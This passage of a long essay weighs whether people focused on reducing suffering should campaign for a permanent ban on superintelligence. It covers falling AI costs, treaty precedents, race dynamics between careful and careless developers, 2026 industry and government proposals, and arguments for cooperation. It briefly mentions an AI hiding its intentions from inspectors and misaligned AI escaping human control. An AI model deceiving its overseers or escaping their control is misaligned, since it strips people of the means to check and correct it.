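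Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a ban could not be permanent. They answer the question *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* with "No. Some other off-ramp will be needed." They expect that researchers would eventually find much more efficient ways to create AI, or that a rogue actor would evade the ban. They want to use the delay to make human researchers far more intelligent through biotechnology, enough to manage the transition safely. They add that humanity's descendants deserve to explore the stars and build a civilisation there, a future that Tomasik's button would have prevented.

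### Falling costs

One reason to expect the risk to rise is that AI keeps getting cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given score with the cheapest capable model has fallen 13-fold a year, based on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025 it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. The decline is fastest just after a model first reaches a score, and two years later it has slowed to 4.7-fold a year.

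These figures measure the cost of running a model, whereas most proposed bans limit training. They also come from a competitive market with enormous investment, which a ban would shut down, and Roodman and Bye suggest that part of the early fall may come from companies dropping the premium they charge for a new ability. A ban would therefore not weaken 13-fold a year. The estimate is more relevant to models that exist before a ban begins. If someone has a copy of a dangerous model, low running costs make it easier to use in secret, and inspectors who look for large training runs would not find it. The best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were already a year or less behind the frontier in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

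Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given capability falls by two-thirds each year as methods improve. At that rate, if a model would take 10^26 operations to train today, a hundred times the treaty's limit, a developer could train an equally capable one within the limit in a little over four years. In less than eight and a half years, the training run would be too small to need monitoring. Governments could keep lowering the thresholds, but they would eventually have to monitor ordinary personal computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

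This is why they want to restrict research as well as chips. If the restrictions slowed the improvement from threefold a year to 10 per cent a year, the same hundredfold reduction would take about 48 years. That would be a great success for a moratorium, but it wouldn't make the ban permanent. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was by itself worth roughly two years of ordinary progress.

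The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that costs could keep falling for a long time. The human brain runs on about 12 watts, so human-level intelligence doesn't inherently need a data centre. He used a published estimate of the brain's computation to work out that it should eventually be possible to train human-level AI with about 10^24 operations, which cost roughly $1 million at the time. The limit in MIRI's treaty is also 10^24 operations. The price of computing has halved every two or three years since 1945. Barnett thought that if a ban on making hardware raised the price tenfold, a decade of further progress might bring it back to its original level.

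### Precedents for restraint

Humanity has nevertheless held back from some technologies. Aguirre mentions limits on nuclear technology, space weapons and the bioengineering of humans. Some of the most useful cases come from Barnett, who opposes a long pause and fears that a short one would become long. He points out that scientists soon lifted their voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Other moratoriums lasted or led to stricter limits. A halt to nuclear testing that began in 1958 led to the 1963 treaty against tests in the atmosphere. Many countries still forbid human cloning and the editing of inheritable genes. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended some of its nuclear power for three months, and the suspension became part of a complete phase-out.

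Barnett thinks the same could happen with AI. If regulators demand proof that a system is safe, developers may be unable to supply it for decades, because an AI might hide its intentions even under close inspection. Computing power would accumulate during a pause, so lifting it could cause a sudden leap in capability, and governments might prefer to extend it. People who want to protect jobs or simply dislike change could also take over the cause. He put the chance of open-ended legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years at 10 to 50 per cent.

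Barnett meant this as a warning, but it is also an argument against Tomasik's premise. Campaigners who won a short pause might get a very long halt without persuading anyone to vote for one, if nobody dared to lift the pause. A suffering reducer who thinks a permanent ban hopeless should therefore not assume that a campaign for a short pause can achieve only that. The longer halt might still not be permanent, and Barnett doubts that states could sustain one for more than a few decades without a global police state.

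The precedents are also too recent to be much evidence about permanence. The 1963 treaty has lasted 63 years, but a treaty with a 1 per cent yearly chance of collapse would have had a 53 per cent chance of lasting that long. We should therefore expect roughly the same record so far whether a ban is permanent or will collapse within a few centuries.

The treaty was also far from complete. France and China did not sign it, and France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The states that did sign could still test underground, and they kept their weapons. The norm against editing inheritable genes was broken at least once. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had helped to create gene-edited babies. Neither failure was disastrous, because the harm was limited and other people did not rush to follow. But a single violation of a ban on superintelligence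 might be enough to defeat its purpose.

A state would also gain little by breaking a ban on human cloning, but Barnett thinks that a state which developed advanced AI while others abstained might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. He compares this with tax havens, which governments have repeatedly tried to eliminate. They survive because each haven profits from undercutting everyone else, and the profit from AI would be much larger.

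A ban could last longer if some powerful group had a permanent interest in it. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, the philosophers Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggest workers, and argue that rapid job losses could unite labour movements across borders behind a ban on frontier research. They prefer this to an earlier proposal by three other philosophers to use AI accidents as warning shots, because serious accidents may never come or may come too late. Unlike MIRI's coalition, people who fear for their jobs would have a reason to keep the ban even after researchers had solved alignment. But the plan depends on letting workers suffer first, and perhaps on speeding up automation. Sterri and Skjelbred concede that this is "ethically dubious" and that mass unemployment might produce a fascist or authoritarian backlash instead. They also don't insist on a permanent ban, since they would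 find reliably aligned AI much more desirable than a blanket ban.

### The government that would keep the ban

Barnett and the advocates of prohibition nearly agree on what a permanent ban would require. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that keeping humanity at its present level of competence forever would take "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities". This is consistent with Tomasik's phrase "extreme measures", and it raises the question of what else a government with that much control would do.

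In the 2013 piece about the button, Tomasik wrote that a totalitarian government might halt technology indefinitely, or that a highly ideological movement might sweep the world. A friend of his thought this unlikely, because people who gain great power usually understand how useful technology is. Tomasik worried more about the religious zeal, barbarity and hatred of outsiders that he expected an anti-technology movement to bring. A dictatorship of that kind might still build AI one day, and he feared that its AI could do much more harm than one from a kinder society. Opposing such a movement could therefore reduce suffering, even though the movement would want to stop the technology he feared.

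How much worse would that later AI have to be to cancel the benefit of the ban? Suppose that without a ban somebody will certainly build superintelligence, and let s be the chance that a ban holds. If the ban fails, the AI that follows causes m times as much net suffering as it would have done without one. The ban reduces expected suffering only if

(1 - s) × m < 1.

m must be below about 1.6 if s is 37 per cent, and below about 1.007 if s is 0.7 per cent. In the second case, a regime that made the eventual AI even 1 per cent worse would do more harm than good. If a ban will probably fail, the character of the people who take over afterwards matters more than the small chance that the ban holds.

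The formula favours a ban if m is below 1, which it might be if a peaceful treaty gave people time to become more compassionate or develop better safeguards. MIRI's plan doesn't require a dictatorship, so Tomasik's worry doesn't apply to it directly. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but they think the alternative is worse, because the first superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in existence. This is a strong argument for a treaty lasting some decades, but it is less convincing for a permanent ban, because every further century gives someone another chance to abuse those powers. Barnett adds that a political culture can outlive the regime that formed it. East Germans, for example, still vote differently from West Germans more than three decades after reunification.

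### Where politics stood in late 2026

Hardly anyone in government or industry was talking about limits on AI when Tomasik first wrote down the premise, between 2011 and 2013, but by the end of 2026 many of the people building it were. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), among them the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic, Dario Amodei. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. They did not ask anyone to use those tools yet. They said each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is close to what Tomasik meant by "someone will continue them".

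In September, Amodei went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. He proposed outside evaluators with access like that of employees, coordination among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable because regulation changes what companies find profitable.

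The White House chose a looser arrangement. At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That month the United States also took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a small beginning compared with the shared inspections that MIRI's treaty needs.

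Amodei returned to the subject in November with an outline for legislation. It would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control the pace of frontier development more generally. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, expects it to bring great benefits and believes that companies can build it safely. He runs one of the companies that would have to stop, so his claim is not strong evidence that stopping is infeasible, though his opposition does make it harder.

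At the end of November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law.

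| Proposal | Kind of halt | What would end or lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues | Conditional prohibition | Proven alignment methods and controls on misuse |
| Future of Life Institute statement | Conditional prohibition | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| Aguirre's closed gates | Conditional prohibition | Enough scientific understanding and capacity to govern AI |
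| *Pacing the Frontier* | None yet, only tools for pacing | Not specified |
| Amodei's outline for legislation | Regulated pacing | No halt to lift |
| OpenAI's limits | Regulated pacing | Adequate safeguards at each limit |
| Proposals in Congress | Regulated pacing | Government permission for a particular model |

Three of these are bans of a kind, and none is permanent. They still weaken Tomasik's premise if it means that nobody could organise any serious restraint. Frontier training turned out to depend on scarce chips from a few suppliers, which inspectors could look for, and the heads of leading companies now say in public that they would like to slow down. A moratorium of some years looks considerably more achievable than it did in 2013.

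The case that a ban could be permanent has hardly improved. Tomasik predicted that those who kept developing AI would come to hold most of the world's power, and that "by selection effect" they would have a strong desire to develop it. The companies that signed the White House accord fit that description fairly well, and even the leaders who want to slow down want to do so in order to build the technology safely. Someone who gave a permanent ban a very small chance in 2013 has reason to raise that estimate slightly, because a long moratorium might become permanent. But most of what has changed since then favours arrangements meant to lead eventually to superintelligence.

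## Who builds AI if careful developers stop

The third premise is that if careful developers stop, less careful ones will build advanced AI instead, and the outcome will contain more suffering. It matters most when a restraint binds only some potential developers, such as a law in one country or a single company's decision to quit. A suffering reducer can accept that someone else will build the technology and still doubt that the outcome will be worse.

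### The selection effect

Tomasik's prediction about who will hold power depends on who stops developing AI first. People who fear a technology are the most willing to abandon it, which leaves it to those who want it most.

Tomasik expects the developers who continue to be enthusiastic about AI, but enthusiasts may still care about suffering, and people with grave doubts about AI may care only about human survival. The premise therefore also requires that the people who would stop are more careful or more compassionate than those who would continue. That is plausible when people stop out of conscience, but less so when a law stops them, because a well-enforced law applies to everyone within its reach, whatever their motives.

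Gloor describes how competition pushes even careful teams to take risks. If the first team to build a superintelligence keeps it off the internet as a precaution, the system has little influence on the world, and other, possibly less careful teams have time to catch up. Gloor argues that closer competition gives each team a stronger incentive to grant its AI risky access to resources and hope the AI's goals are right. If a careful team in the lead stops, its rivals catch up and this pressure grows. If a careful team that was behind stops, the leader may have more room for caution.

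In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, who was then helping to get AI companies to adopt voluntary safety policies, applied similar reasoning to regulation. He would have favoured a worldwide pause if everyone had shared his views, but he feared that campaigners might win only a partial one. Researchers might move to countries without regulation, or governments might ban large training runs but leave people free to improve chips and training methods. A law with many loopholes might work as an "honor system", in which the people most worried about AI withdrew and the least worried raced ahead. Safety work would then fall further behind AI's capabilities.

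Karnofsky thought an American law against training AI beyond the current frontier would probably be good if it had broad public support, even before other countries joined, because it would show them how seriously the United States took the danger. He thought a partial pause would be bad if it rested on executive orders the next president would likely overturn, with patchy enforcement and no effect on hardware or methods. He had little confidence in either judgement, and he disclosed that he was married to the president of Anthropic and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

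The harm from an honour system also depends on what the careful companies do after they stop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful companies do 40 units of capability research and 20 of safety research a year, while the others do 60 and 6. Together they do 26 units of safety research for every 100 of capability research. If the careful companies close, the ratio falls to 10 for every 100. If they stop only their capability research and keep their safety researchers, it rises to about 43 for every 100, but this higher ratio is useful only if the remaining companies adopt what the safety researchers find.

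### When abstaining reduces suffering

A small model shows how much the premise depends on the difference between careful and careless developers. Suppose somebody is certain to build superintelligence if nobody holds back, and careful developers will get there first with probability c. Their AI would cause expected suffering s1, and a careless developer's AI would cause s2. If the careful developers abstain, careless ones still build superintelligence with probability q. Expected suffering is then

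- c × s1 + (1 - c) × s2 if the careful developers carry on
- q × s2 if they abstain.

Abstaining therefore helps only if

q < 1 - c(1 - s1/s2).

If c is 0.5 and s1/s2 is 0.6, meaning that a careful developer's AI would cause 40 per cent less suffering, the threshold is 0.8. Careful developers should then abstain only if there is more than a one-in-five chance that nobody else would build superintelligence.

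| Chance that careful developers come first | Threshold for q if s1/s2 = 0.3 | If s1/s2 = 0.6 | If s1/s2 = 0.9 | If s1/s2 = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 1.18 |

The argument reverses in the last column. If a careful developer's AI would cause more suffering than a careless one's, the threshold is above 1, and abstaining helps even if careless developers are certain to succeed. If both would cause the same amount, abstaining helps whenever it leaves any chance that nobody builds superintelligence.

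Someone who mainly fears extinction can reasonably think that careful developers would do far less harm than careless ones, but a suffering reducer has less reason to think so. Careful developers are better at keeping an AI under human control, but Tomasik put the chance that a human-controlled AI would lead to less suffering than an uncontrolled one at only 52 per cent. Suppose careful developers always keep control and careless ones always lose it. Suppose also that control halves the amount of suffering with a probability of 52 per cent and raises it by half with a probability of 48 per cent. The ratio s1/s2 is then 0.98. With c at 0.5, abstaining would help if it gave the world just over a 1 per cent chance of never getting superintelligence. Careful work could even make things worse, for instance through a near miss, in which an AI's goals are close to the intended ones but differ in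 a way that causes much suffering.

Tomasik used an inequality of the same form to ask whether humans should colonise space before aliens do. He supposed that colonisation guided by human values would cause half as much suffering as colonisation by aliens, and that there was an even chance that human values would stop guiding it. Colonising first would then reduce suffering only if the probability that aliens would otherwise come was above 0.75, which is also the figure the formula above gives when c and s1/s2 are both 0.5. Tomasik found it hard to be that confident about aliens, so on these numbers humans should not colonise space to pre-empt them. It is easier to be confident that a careful AI company has rivals.

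His point about losing control applies to AI companies too. If a careful developer's AI has a 50% chance of escaping control, and would then cause as much suffering as a careless developer's AI, s1/s2 rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and the threshold rises from 0.8 to 0.9.

The model also assumes that careless developers behave the same way whoever else is in the race, but by Gloor's reasoning they might not. If less competition made their AI 10 per cent less harmful, abstaining would help at any q below 0.89. If their AI became 10 per cent more harmful instead, q would have to be below about 0.73.

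A ban that bound everyone equally would avoid much of this problem. If it collapsed and everyone resumed from the same relative positions, the careful developers would have lost nothing, and any chance of lasting success would be a gain. But a ban may instead fail because somebody cheats. The careful developers would then have stopped for nothing, and the first superintelligence would come from a developer willing to break the law in secret.

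### More groups at the frontier

Suffering reducers also make a version of the race argument that is more about the number of developers than their character. A pause might give more groups time to reach the frontier, and several powerful AIs with different goals might threaten or fight one another. The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of groups. For example, going from three groups to six raises the number of rival pairs from three to fifteen.

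In a 2025 online exchange, someone put this objection to Greg Colbourn. Tremlett (2025), in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, introduces him as a donor to PauseAI and an advocate for its cause. Colbourn answered that what the objector described "wouldn't really be a pause". He said a proper moratorium would include a global taboo on research into artificial general intelligence, strong enough that as few people would do it as now work on eugenics.

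The objector replied that other groups could still study existing research and build power supplies and data centres during the pause, so more of them would be ready to train frontier models when it ended. Colbourn said that no realistic pause would end without a global consensus to accept the remaining risk. The objector then asked whether one country might opt out and others follow, and whether anyone should trust a global consensus to take s-risks into account. Colbourn thought the superpowers' participation mattered most, because they could enforce the moratorium on others. He didn't trust a global consensus to handle s-risks well, but thought it would be far better than what we have now.

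Colbourn is right that the objection applies to some pauses much more than to others. If governments halt only large training runs, trailing groups can keep buying chips and learning from the leaders' published work. If governments also freeze chips and research, as the treaty Scher and colleagues drafted would, those groups have much less opportunity to catch up. A pause should also be compared with not pausing, since falling costs would bring more groups to the frontier anyway.

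The taboo is a less convincing part of Colbourn's answer. A taboo is likely to bind only the people who already had scruples, so without enforcement it is another honour system. His reply therefore depends on the superpowers' willingness to enforce the moratorium. The objection also still applies if the moratorium later collapses, because the groups that had prepared in the meantime would all be free to start.

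Colbourn's own estimates make the risk of conflict seem worth accepting to prevent extinction. Tremlett records that Colbourn put the chance of misaligned superintelligence wiping out the biosphere this century at about 90 per cent without a well-enforced global moratorium. But a suffering reducer can't tell from an estimate of extinction risk how much a moratorium would reduce suffering, or how much extra conflict would be worth accepting to get one.

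### Leaders and followers in 2026

American companies often point to China when they explain why they can't slow down. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip* (2026) offers some evidence of how much Chinese developers depend on the companies they are chasing. It describes their growing use of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of learning from American models.

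The United States has tightened its chip controls and acted against distillation. As a result, Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind their competitors, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026).

This is evidence against the simplest form of the premise, that followers keep advancing at the same speed whatever the leaders do. A developer can save much work by learning from a stronger model, but it has nothing better to copy once it catches up. If all the American companies stopped improving their models, their Chinese rivals would probably slow down as they approached the same level, because they would have to do more original research with fewer chips.

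The evidence is indirect, though. It shows that followers are set back when the United States withholds chips and model outputs, but an American pause wouldn't by itself withhold chips. If American companies bought fewer chips, manufacturers would have more reason to sell elsewhere, so a government that wanted the pause to slow China would have to keep its export controls in place.

However, Reuters points out that distillation could undercut the chip controls, because developers can acquire abilities without repeating all the work that produced them. Nine months is also a short time for anyone who wants to prevent superintelligence permanently. Even if Chinese companies needed three times as long to close that gap without help, they would catch up a little over two years after American progress stopped.

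An American AI company's closest rivals are other American companies, which have plenty of chips and build their own frontier models. Fortune (2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as locked in steep competition. If either stopped alone, the other could carry on without having to distil another company's models. Anthropic's history offers a partial test. Its founders left OpenAI in 2021 and presented their new company as the more responsible one, and OpenAI kept building AI without them. But the founders then built a competitor, which may have sped up the race, so the case doesn't show what would have happened if they had stopped building AI.

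In the model, q is probably very close to 1 when only one American company stops. It is lower, at least for some years, when all the American companies stop together and their government keeps chips away from everyone else. The race argument is therefore a strong objection to one company stopping alone, but a weaker one to a coordinated halt among the leaders.

### The companies' version of the argument

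AI companies use the same premise to justify building the technology. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that its staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". According to Fortune (2026), he attributed this to the theory that no rival would act as responsibly as they would. In November, Amodei gave a similar reason not to pause, saying he feared that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first.

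Unlike these companies, a suffering-focused charity doesn't build frontier models, so it has no lead to lose by opposing them. The premise gives it a reason to avoid campaigns that would remove only careful developers, but not campaigns that would mainly restrain careless ones. It also gives the charity no reason to help anyone win the race.

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, attacked the companies' version of the argument in *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". The centre also accused the company of abandoning in February its unilateral commitments to pause (Constantin 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).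 Dan Hendrycks, who runs the centre, warned of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

These accusations are mainly about s1. If Anthropic is no safer than its rivals, it can't justify building superintelligence by saying they would do it worse. The signatories don't estimate what would happen if Anthropic stopped. They would probably disagree about whether it should, since they include three leaders of PauseAI's organisations and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

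The blogger Scott Alexander argued against the view that worried companies and employees should stop unilaterally and raise awareness, which he shortened to SURA. He wanted to keep open a fallback plan, which Vitalik Buterin (2026) summarises in *Contra Scott on SURA*. Under this plan, companies that take the danger seriously would widen their lead over the rest, pause together just before AI became dangerously superintelligent, and use the time to make one system safe. They would release it at the last moment before the others caught up.

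Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that anyone who believes they are the good side can use this reasoning. If ten developers each think their own AI would cause the least suffering, all ten have a reason to race, though at most a few of them can be right. The argument can then help create the competition that Gloor fears. Alexander replied that his first choice was a mutual pause that included governments, and his second was a pause among the most safety-minded companies (quoted in Pace, 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*). Another critic, Mowshowitz (2026), also notes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander supports a global pause. Mowshowitz thinks the practical differences between the two sides are smaller than they look.

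In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) suggests that a company halt its capability research, move the staff to safety work and products, and resume training if its pause doesn't lead others to pause too. Resuming would limit the harm from a failed pause, because the company wouldn't leave the field to others for good. Suppose again that c is 0.5 and s1/s2 is 0.6, so that expected suffering without any pause is 0.8 × s2. If a failed conditional pause reduced c to 0.45, expected suffering would rise to 0.82 × s2. If a successful one led to a joint pause that prevented a tenth of the suffering, it would fall to 0.72 × s2. The attempt would be worth making if it had more than a 20 per cent chance of success. If the careful developers instead vowed never to return, and careless ones were sure to build superintelligence when the pause failed,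 the attempt would need a chance of about 71 per cent.

Irving doesn't think such a policy would be easy to agree on. A company would have to judge whether its rivals were really responding to its pause, and companies seldom act on such ambiguous evidence.

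## What a campaign would cost in allies and compromise

Suffering reducers are few, and many more people want humanity to have a long and technologically advanced future. A campaign to stop AI would set the two groups against each other. The fourth premise is that suffering reducers would lose more from this conflict than they could hope to gain. It comes mainly from a passage in Tomasik's essay headed "Why we should remain cooperative".

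The passage mixes an argument about bargaining with one about reputation. Suffering reducers can get more by trading their acceptance of advanced technology for safeguards than by fighting it, and if they do fight it, people may come to hate them. In a later essay, Tomasik adds the principle that people with different values should help one another when doing so takes little sacrifice. Any of these arguments could fail while the others still held. The bargaining argument fails if the other side doesn't keep the bargain, for instance, but a bad reputation does harm even if nobody has made one.

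Tomasik came to this position reluctantly. He credits Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, with encouraging him to think about cooperation with other value systems. He resisted Shulman's claim at first but later decided it was right.

### Trading acceptance for safeguards

Tomasik imagines a trade in which suffering reducers let others spread into space, and in return the others take precautions, such as not seeding planets with wildlife and not running simulations that contain suffering. He thinks this gives suffering reducers a better chance of getting "an appreciable fraction" of what they want. They would also benefit if colonisation turned out to reduce suffering.

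Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, shows how opposing sides can both gain by compromising. In his example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them. Each side has a 50 per cent chance of controlling the first AGI and imposing its values. Winning is worth 100 to either side and losing is worth 0, so each side's expected value is 50. Suppose they agree instead to remove 60 per cent of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. If the ecologists consider this about 60 per cent as good as total victory, both sides get about 60 for certain.

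Compromise works because both sides can satisfy their most important wishes first. It would fail for someone who thought the value of a happy brain grew with the square of its size. That person would prefer a 50% chance of getting all the matter in the universe to a guaranteed half of it, because half the matter would yield only a quarter of the value. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

Suffering reducers, however, have far less than a 50 per cent chance of total victory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they have a 1 per cent chance of stopping advanced AI for good. In a fight they can expect 1 point out of 100, and the people who want to build AI can expect 99. Now suppose the builders could prevent 30 per cent of the expected suffering through safeguards that lower their own score by half a point. If they agree to this in exchange for peace, suffering reducers get 30 points and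 the builders get 99.5. The deal is so good because the safeguards matter much more to suffering reducers than to the builders. In Tomasik's example, a company trains robots with an algorithm that makes them suffer, and legislators let it keep using the algorithm only where it can show an ethics committee a clear need.

In the same example, the builders expect to lose only 1 point in a fight, so they have no reason to concede more than that to avoid one. If suffering reducers had a 0.1 per cent chance of winning, the builders would concede at most a tenth of a point. The harder it is to win a permanent ban, the less anyone will concede to suffering reducers for not seeking one. The second premise of the case for shaping AI therefore weakens this part of the fourth.

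Tomasik accepts that the terms of a bargain reflect each side's power. He expected the movement against wild-animal suffering to grow, so he would not have settled early for small concessions. He compares the choice to a start-up deciding whether to sell, and notes that waiting can go wrong. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012.

### What repetition can enforce

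No court could enforce a bargain between suffering reducers and AI builders, and nobody has the authority to agree to one on behalf of either side. Tomasik relies instead on the fact that the two groups will keep dealing with each other.

He explains the idea with a university fair in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014). Two clubs promote rival text editors, and each considers the other's harmful. A club can help to organise the fair, which attracts visitors for everyone, or it can work only on its own booth. After subtracting half a point for every recruit the rival gains, the clubs score as follows:

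| | Rival helps | Rival works on its own booth |
|---|---|---|
| Your club helps | 10 each | You -2.5, rival 20 |
| Your club works on its own booth | You 20, rival -2.5 | 7.5 each |

Whatever the rival does, your club scores 10 points more by looking after itself. But if both clubs do this, they get 7.5 points each instead of the 10 they could have had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and repeating it changes the incentives. A club that lets its rival down gains 10 points once, then loses 2.5 points a year if the rival never helps again. With these numbers, a club does at least as well by cooperating if each fair has at least an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another.

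The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments in which computer programs played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against one another. Tomasik notes that the most successful programs were "nice", meaning they never defected first, and that it also helped to be "provocable", meaning to answer defection with defection. He concludes that suffering reducers should start by cooperating with space colonisers. If the colonisers show no movement towards reducing suffering, suffering reducers should stop cooperating until they do.

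The "provocable" clause makes the fourth premise conditional, and could even justify a campaign against AI if the builders had taken what suffering reducers offered and given nothing back. In the essay about the fair, Tomasik says President Obama kept making concessions to Republicans and got nothing in return, and concludes that when niceness repeatedly fails "one has to go on the offensive". But it is hard to tell when niceness has failed. Tomasik says the effects of a large organisation's policies are hard to measure, and the organisation may have been planning an apparent concession anyway.

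The argument from repetition also requires the game to continue. Tomasik concedes that a race to control the first AGI is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, though he notes that the parties can cooperate or defect at many steps along the way. Once somebody controls a superintelligence, they no longer need anything from suffering reducers and have no selfish reason to honour an earlier understanding with them. The argument was therefore stronger in 2013, when more rounds seemed to remain.

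Deals between moral views are possible in principle. In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord describes Victoria, who cares most about animals, and Paul, who cares about poverty. Paul becomes a vegetarian, and in return Victoria gives 1 per cent of her income to poverty charities. Each thinks the exchange does more good than they could have done alone. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that the most likely route to a mostly great future is some form of trade or compromise between people whose ethical views partly converge.

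Such deals seem to be rare between organised movements, however. In 2008 Ord proposed that charities for and against gun control cancel out part of their spending and give the money to a cause they both support. Five years later Tomasik had heard of couples who agreed not to vote because their votes would cancel out, but he hadn't heard of any organisation making a similar deal with donations. He suggests that each side may overestimate how effective its own money is. If charities with budgets and boards can't manage such a trade, one over the future of technology looks much harder.

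### The cost of making enemies

Goodwill may matter even without a deal. Suppose the builders would adopt the safeguards worth 30 points because they too dislike suffering, but would adopt fewer if suffering reducers campaigned against them. With a 1 per cent chance of winning a permanent ban, the campaign would do more harm than good if the lost safeguards were worth more than about 0.7 points.

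| Chance of winning a permanent ban | Most the builders would give up to avoid the fight | Loss of safeguards that would cancel the campaign's benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 points | 7.8 points |
| 1% | 1 point | 0.7 points |
| 0.1% | 0.1 points | 0.07 points |

A small chance of victory weakens suffering reducers in a negotiation and makes it easier for their campaign to backfire. The calculation assumes that campaigning makes the builders less willing to adopt safeguards. But it might make them more willing, since companies sometimes make concessions to avoid something worse.

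Tomasik worries that suffering reducers could become a "despised group". He says eugenics is more taboo than it would have been without the Nazi atrocities. People smear critics of technology by associating them with the Unabomber, who killed three people with homemade bombs. A few violent activists, and even the antics of the campaign group PETA, can damage the reputation of everyone who cares about animals. Nearly everyone already wants to prevent suffering, and he fears that antagonism could erode this shared concern. He calls cooperation "arguably the only net-positive option".

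These examples don't show much about a lawful campaign for a treaty. The Nazis and the Unabomber murdered people, and only PETA's publicity stunts resemble ordinary advocacy. But campaigning for a permanent ban carries a particular risk for suffering reducers. To argue for it on their own grounds, they would have to say that an empty galaxy is better than the one most people hope for, and many listeners would think they wanted human extinction.

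Vinding (2020), in *Why altruists should be cooperative*, adds a reason to cooperate that is specific to s-risks. Many of the worst scenarios involve agents who cause suffering deliberately, out of hatred or in a conflict. Altruists who provoke others needlessly make it more likely that somebody will attack what they care about, and few others care enough to defend it. But he also warns that a desire to conform or a fear of confrontation can make cooperation "harmfully overaccommodating". A small group whose friends, funders and colleagues mostly want advanced AI should take that warning seriously.

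### Cooperation as a principle

The essay about the fair also recommends, as a general rule, helping other value systems significantly when this takes little sacrifice, and giving up small benefits to avoid harming them, unless their supporters are working against you. One reason is moral uncertainty, since you would have held other values with different genes and a different upbringing, and you may yet change your mind. Another is that each act of cooperation strengthens a norm that protects everyone, including minorities. Tomasik advises against breaking the rule in secret, partly because being found out once could ruin your reputation.

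Gloor applies similar reasoning to the future in which 99 per cent of people flourish and 1 per cent suffer. If the suffering had a single cause, a remedy that removed only that cause would be good under nearly every value system, but one that also prevented the happiness would be good under very few. Gloor therefore advises altruists to choose targeted remedies, such as restricting algorithms that cause suffering. A permanent ban on superintelligence would also prevent any happiness the technology might have created.

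This is the most convincing of the three arguments when targeted remedies exist and work. Otherwise, the compromise leaves people and animals to suffer. The rule also covers only small sacrifices. Someone who thought that a permanent ban had a good chance of success, and that no amount of happiness could make up for torture, would not consider giving up the ban a small sacrifice.

The rule also applies to people who want to colonise space, who Tomasik thinks should focus on making colonisation more humane rather than more likely. A supporter of a ban could reply that companies racing to build superintelligence have already broken the rule by imposing an enormous risk on people without their consent.

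### The guidelines of 2019

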